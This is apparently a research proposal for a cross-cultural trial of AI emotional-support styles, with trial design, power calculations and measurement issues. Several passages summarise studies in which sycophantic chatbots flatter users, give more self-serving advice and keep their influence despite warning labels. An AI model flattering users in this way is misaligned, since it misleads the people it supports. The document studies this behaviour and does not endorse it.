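She writes back that she did nothing wrong, since her sister only pays for the medicine. This gives the assistant a reason to disagree, and it replies, "You've been doing the visits, and I can see why you're worn out. But paying for his medicine is part of looking after him, so it isn't fair to say she leaves everything to others. I'd take that back in the message."

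The user says she doesn't need the sympathy and would prefer a straight answer. The assistant becomes more direct without changing its judgement: "I'd take back the comment about her leaving all the work to others, then ask her to cover two appointments a month." It asks whether she wants replies like this in future or just today. She says just today, so it doesn't save the preference.

If she had said instead that she couldn't face this tonight, the assistant could have dropped the subject and saved the draft for the morning, but it still shouldn't have told her the accusation was fair.

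## How to test whether culturally adapted support helps

The woman in Chicago got replies that suited her because she said what she wanted. No trial appears to have tested whether an assistant should start differently with a woman in Osaka or Monterrey. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people in several societies to different kinds of support.

### Trials that come close

The closest trial varied a chatbot's manner in six countries, but only in everyday conversation. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, recruited 400 people each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, informal language and uneven response times, some were warm and asked friendly questions, some had both sets of features, and some had neither.

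Overall, people sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least (by 0.25 standard deviations), but they entrusted it with no more money in a game. Brazilians reported trusting human-like versions more and being more willing to use them again. Japanese participants reported less of both for the version that had a human-like presentation but no added warmth, so this doesn't show that they dislike comfort. The country results are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. An upload problem also kept the researchers from registering their analysis plan in time.

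Trials about actual troubles have mostly taken place in one country:

- ISRCTN's *AI Feedback and workplace social support* (2026), an entry in a register of trials, describes 109 Japanese gig workers who received either praise or criticism from a chatbot. The researchers collected the data in May 2025 and registered the trial a year later. The entry gives no results.
- *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) compared GPT-4 with supportive instructions, ordinary GPT-4 and a waiting list among 60 Afghan women. It concludes that the instructions mattered more than the model, but the groups were very small.
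- *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* tested a culturally adapted chatbot with Chinese students. Compared with a waiting list, it reduced depression by 0.71 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.60. Without an unadapted chatbot for comparison, nobody can tell whether the adaptation helped.

### A design with one judgement and several manners

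The trial needs at least three countries, and Mexico, Japan and the United States would be a good choice. In the survey by Thomson and colleagues, relational mobility was high in Mexico and the United States and low in Japan, while researchers usually class Mexico and Japan as collectivist. Mexicans should therefore respond like Americans if relational mobility determines which support works, and like Japanese people if collectivism does. Hungary would add the missing combination, because its relational mobility is close to Japan's but it usually ranks as individualist.

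The four countries also differ in religion, wealth and much else, so the trial could rule out an explanation more easily than establish one. It would also provide little evidence about Asian Americans, the subjects of much of the original research, unless the researchers recruited a separate sample of them.

Participants would first describe a recent quarrel of their own. Cheng and colleagues asked people to recall a conflict similar to one of four examples, which would help to keep the quarrels comparable across countries. A language model that doesn't know the participant's country or group would then write a short judgement of what was fair. Only then would a computer assign the participant to a group at random. For the quarrel over the father's care, the groups might look like this:

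| Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The assistant accepts the user's feelings, then gives the judgement | "It hurts when your sister won't talk to you. But she pays for the medicine, so it was unfair to say she does nothing." |
| Advice | The assistant gives the judgement as part of a plan | "She pays for the medicine, so take back what you said. Then suggest two dates for hospital visits." |
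| Company | The assistant talks about something else and gives the judgement in its last message | "What did you think of the film's ending?" |
| Challenge | The assistant disputes the accusation at once | "That was unfair. She pays for the medicine." |
| Control | The participant rests, then reads the judgement | "She pays for the medicine, so it was unfair to say she does nothing." |

Researchers would measure distress just before the company and control groups read the judgement, and at the same point in the other groups. The control group rests instead of doing an unrelated task because such a task might calm people, as writing about campus landmarks may have done in the cortisol experiment. The company group wouldn't receive purely implicit support, since everyone has to describe the quarrel at the start.

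Instructions about manner can also change the advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the agreeing assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other assistants'. In the proposed trial, coders who don't know which group each conversation came from should therefore read a sample and record what the assistant presented as fair. Native speakers should check each manner in each language, because Mexican participants' dislike of clumsy Spanish could be mistaken for a dislike of comfort.

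Replies should also be of similar length. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the chatbot wrote about 57 words per turn and human listeners about 15, which makes it harder to know what people were responding to.

Before random assignment, participants should say which of the four kinds of support they want. About a fifth will happen to be assigned the kind they asked for. Researchers can then test whether a person's request or their country better predicts what helps them. That paper's title suggests that choosing may itself matter, so another group could receive whatever support its members choose.

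### How many people the trial needs

The main claim is about an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. Suppose in Japan, company reduces distress by 0.25 standard deviations more than validation does, but in the United States, it reduces distress by 0.05 less. The interaction is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30 standard deviations.

Let *n* be the number of people in each cell, such as Japanese participants in the company group. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, each cell's average has a variance of 1/*n*. The interaction combines four independent averages, so their variances add up:

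variance = 1/*n* + 1/*n* + 1/*n* + 1/*n* = 4/*n*

The standard error is the square root of this, 2/√*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction at the 5 per cent level, its true size *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 4 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² ≈ 31.4 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an interaction of 0.3 therefore requires about 350 people per cell. The cortisol experiment had 13 or 14 per cell, enough to reliably detect only an interaction of about 1.5 or larger. The six-country trial by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had roughly 100 per cell, enough to reliably detect an interaction of 0.56 or larger.

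| True interaction | People per cell | Total for two groups in two countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 87 | 350 |
| 0.30 | 349 | 1,400 |
| 0.15 | 1,395 | 5,600 |

According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which here would be the average difference between two kinds of support across both countries. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people. A stricter significance level or higher power requires even more. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a total sample of 2,656 for an interaction of 0.3, which is about what the formula gives for a 1 per cent significance level and 90 per cent power.

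Even an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations may be optimistic. In the three-week American trial, the agreeing and neutral assistants differed by only about 0.2 standard deviations in their effects on advice seeking and social satisfaction. If the difference is that small in every country, the effect would have to change direction between countries to produce an interaction of 0.3.

Five groups in each of four countries, with 350 people per cell, would require 7,000 participants. The researchers could halve this number by comparing the two countries with high relational mobility against the two with low relational mobility. Because each side would combine two countries, 175 people per cell would be enough, or 3,500 in all. The researchers could also regroup the same participants to test collectivism. But with 175 people per cell, a comparison between two single countries would reliably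 detect only interactions above about 0.42.

The trial must also allow for people who drop out. In the three-week trial, 15.7 per cent of those assigned to an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions. At that rate, a trial would need to start with about 4,150 people for 3,500 to finish. Longer studies can lose far more. *Living with AI Companions* began with 1,182 people and had 439 at follow-up about a year later. Researchers should check whether more people leave the challenge group, since those who remain may be the ones who didn't mind being challenged.

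Some of the many possible comparisons will look significant by chance, so the researchers should register one main comparison in advance. A result close to zero would still be useful. With 350 per cell, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.21 in either direction, so such a result would make a large cultural difference unlikely.

### Problems with comparing countries

Response styles are habits in how people use a rating scale, whatever the question. Random assignment removes some of their effects. If Japanese participants rate everything half a point lower, the shift affects every Japanese group equally and cancels out when researchers compare them. But if they tend to choose answers near the middle, a true difference of 1 point might appear as 0.6. The support would then seem to work less well in Japan, a false interaction between culture and support.

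Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same descriptions of distressed people, and by recording behaviour as well as ratings. They can also standardise scores within each country, but this may remove real differences too. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rescaled message lengths using the shortest and longest individual averages in each country, so the results depend heavily on the two people with those averages.

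People may also rate themselves by comparison with others in their own country. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, by Heine, Lehman and colleagues, calls this the reference-group effect. In its example, a man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels short where the average is 6 feet. Comparing their answers would wrongly suggest that the first man is taller. The researchers also found larger differences in collectivism between people of different cultural backgrounds within one country than between people in different countries.

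The reference group effect may not be universal. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* shows that people in richer countries rate their own social and economic status higher, which wouldn't happen if they compared themselves only with neighbours. But people probably know more about other countries' wealth than about how often friends there confide in each other. It is therefore safer to ask "How many people did you tell this week?" than to ask whether someone confides "a lot".

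A translated scale may not measure what the original does, as the dialectical thinking scale that failed in India shows. Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the questions back into the original language, catches some errors. Researchers should also test measurement invariance, which is whether people's answers relate to the underlying feeling in the same way in each country. They can compare the effects of support between countries only if an equal change in distress produces an equal change in answers. Comparing average distress also requires that people with equal distress give equal answers.

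Milfont and colleagues tested the invariance of the relational mobility scale with 7,343 people across Brazil's 27 states before comparing scores, but they did not have to translate it. *Friendships are more group‐oriented in the United Kingdom than in Japan* reports the same Cronbach's alpha (.85) for the scale in both countries, which is encouraging but shows only that the answers are consistent within each country. Researchers might also use *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) to check whether participants notice flattery, but they would first have to translate it and test its invariance.

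Students don't represent a country's adults well, because they are young and educated, and they may differ from other adults more in one country than in another. Quotas for age, education and region would help, but online panels can still be unrepresentative. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues kept 2,400 participants and excluded 1,212 others, mostly for failing attention checks. A future trial should report such exclusions by country.

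Familiarity with AI also varies by country. According to *From Chatbots to Confidants*, 59 per cent of British respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with about 20 per cent in France, Germany and the Netherlands. If a trial recruited only such users, its British participants would be more typical of their country than its Dutch ones. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of more than 35,000 people in 35 countries, in which cultural background helped to predict whether people would trust an AI as a doctor, teacher or companion.

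Attitudes towards AI can affect ratings of the support. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, Keung and So (2025) told some of their 110 participants in Hong Kong that their chatbot was a human counsellor and others that it was an AI. Fear of AI lowered their ratings of the support. Researchers should therefore recruit people with and without experience of AI, measure their experience and attitudes before the conversation, and balance the groups on both. A short practice chat would also help newcomers.

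### What to measure

Distress is the most immediate outcome. Participants should rate it before and after the conversation and again the next day, because being challenged by the assistant may increase distress at first but reduce it later.

The researchers should then ask, "What did the assistant think of what you did?" Participants would answer in their own words, and coders who don't know which group each participant was in would compare the answers with the original judgement. This would show whether participants understood the judgement in a gentle reply. If Hungarians in the validation group think the assistant approved of their accusation, its manner has changed the message they received.

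Researchers could measure repair by asking participants to write to the person they quarrelled with and to report weeks later whether they made contact. An apology should count as a good result only when the participant was judged to owe one, because otherwise an assistant that made everyone apologise would score best.

Participants should write these letters without AI help, because a letter written with AI would partly reflect the assistant's style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese and American participants kept most of the AI's draft, which moved their writing away from their own cultures' styles.

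Three or four weeks later, participants should report how often they saw, phoned or messaged other people, and whether they discussed the quarrel with anyone. These should be separate questions, because someone who has dinner with an aunt without mentioning the quarrel may be getting implicit support. Asking them would address a serious gap in existing research. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* that none of the chatbot studies they reviewed had measured whether people sought help or went on from the chatbot to other people.

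Ratings of the assistant are worth collecting, but they can't replace these outcomes, since Naveed and Fain found that approval can differ from benefit. Ratings can also change while an assistant's influence stays the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot, and warnings changed how they saw the chatbot but not its influence on them.

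Early benefits may also disappear. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a fact-checking chatbot with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The chatbot slightly improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones (0.097 standard deviations), but the advantage was gone a week later. They also cite an experiment in the United States and India in which people who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than people who read a list, but were worse at spotting misinformation. The effects of emotional support may last longer or fade faster than those of a factual correction, so the trial needs the later measurements too.

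With each participant's permission, researchers could also ask the other person in the quarrel, such as a sister, a month later whether things had improved. Many participants would refuse, especially those whose quarrels were still going on, so these answers should only supplement the main results.
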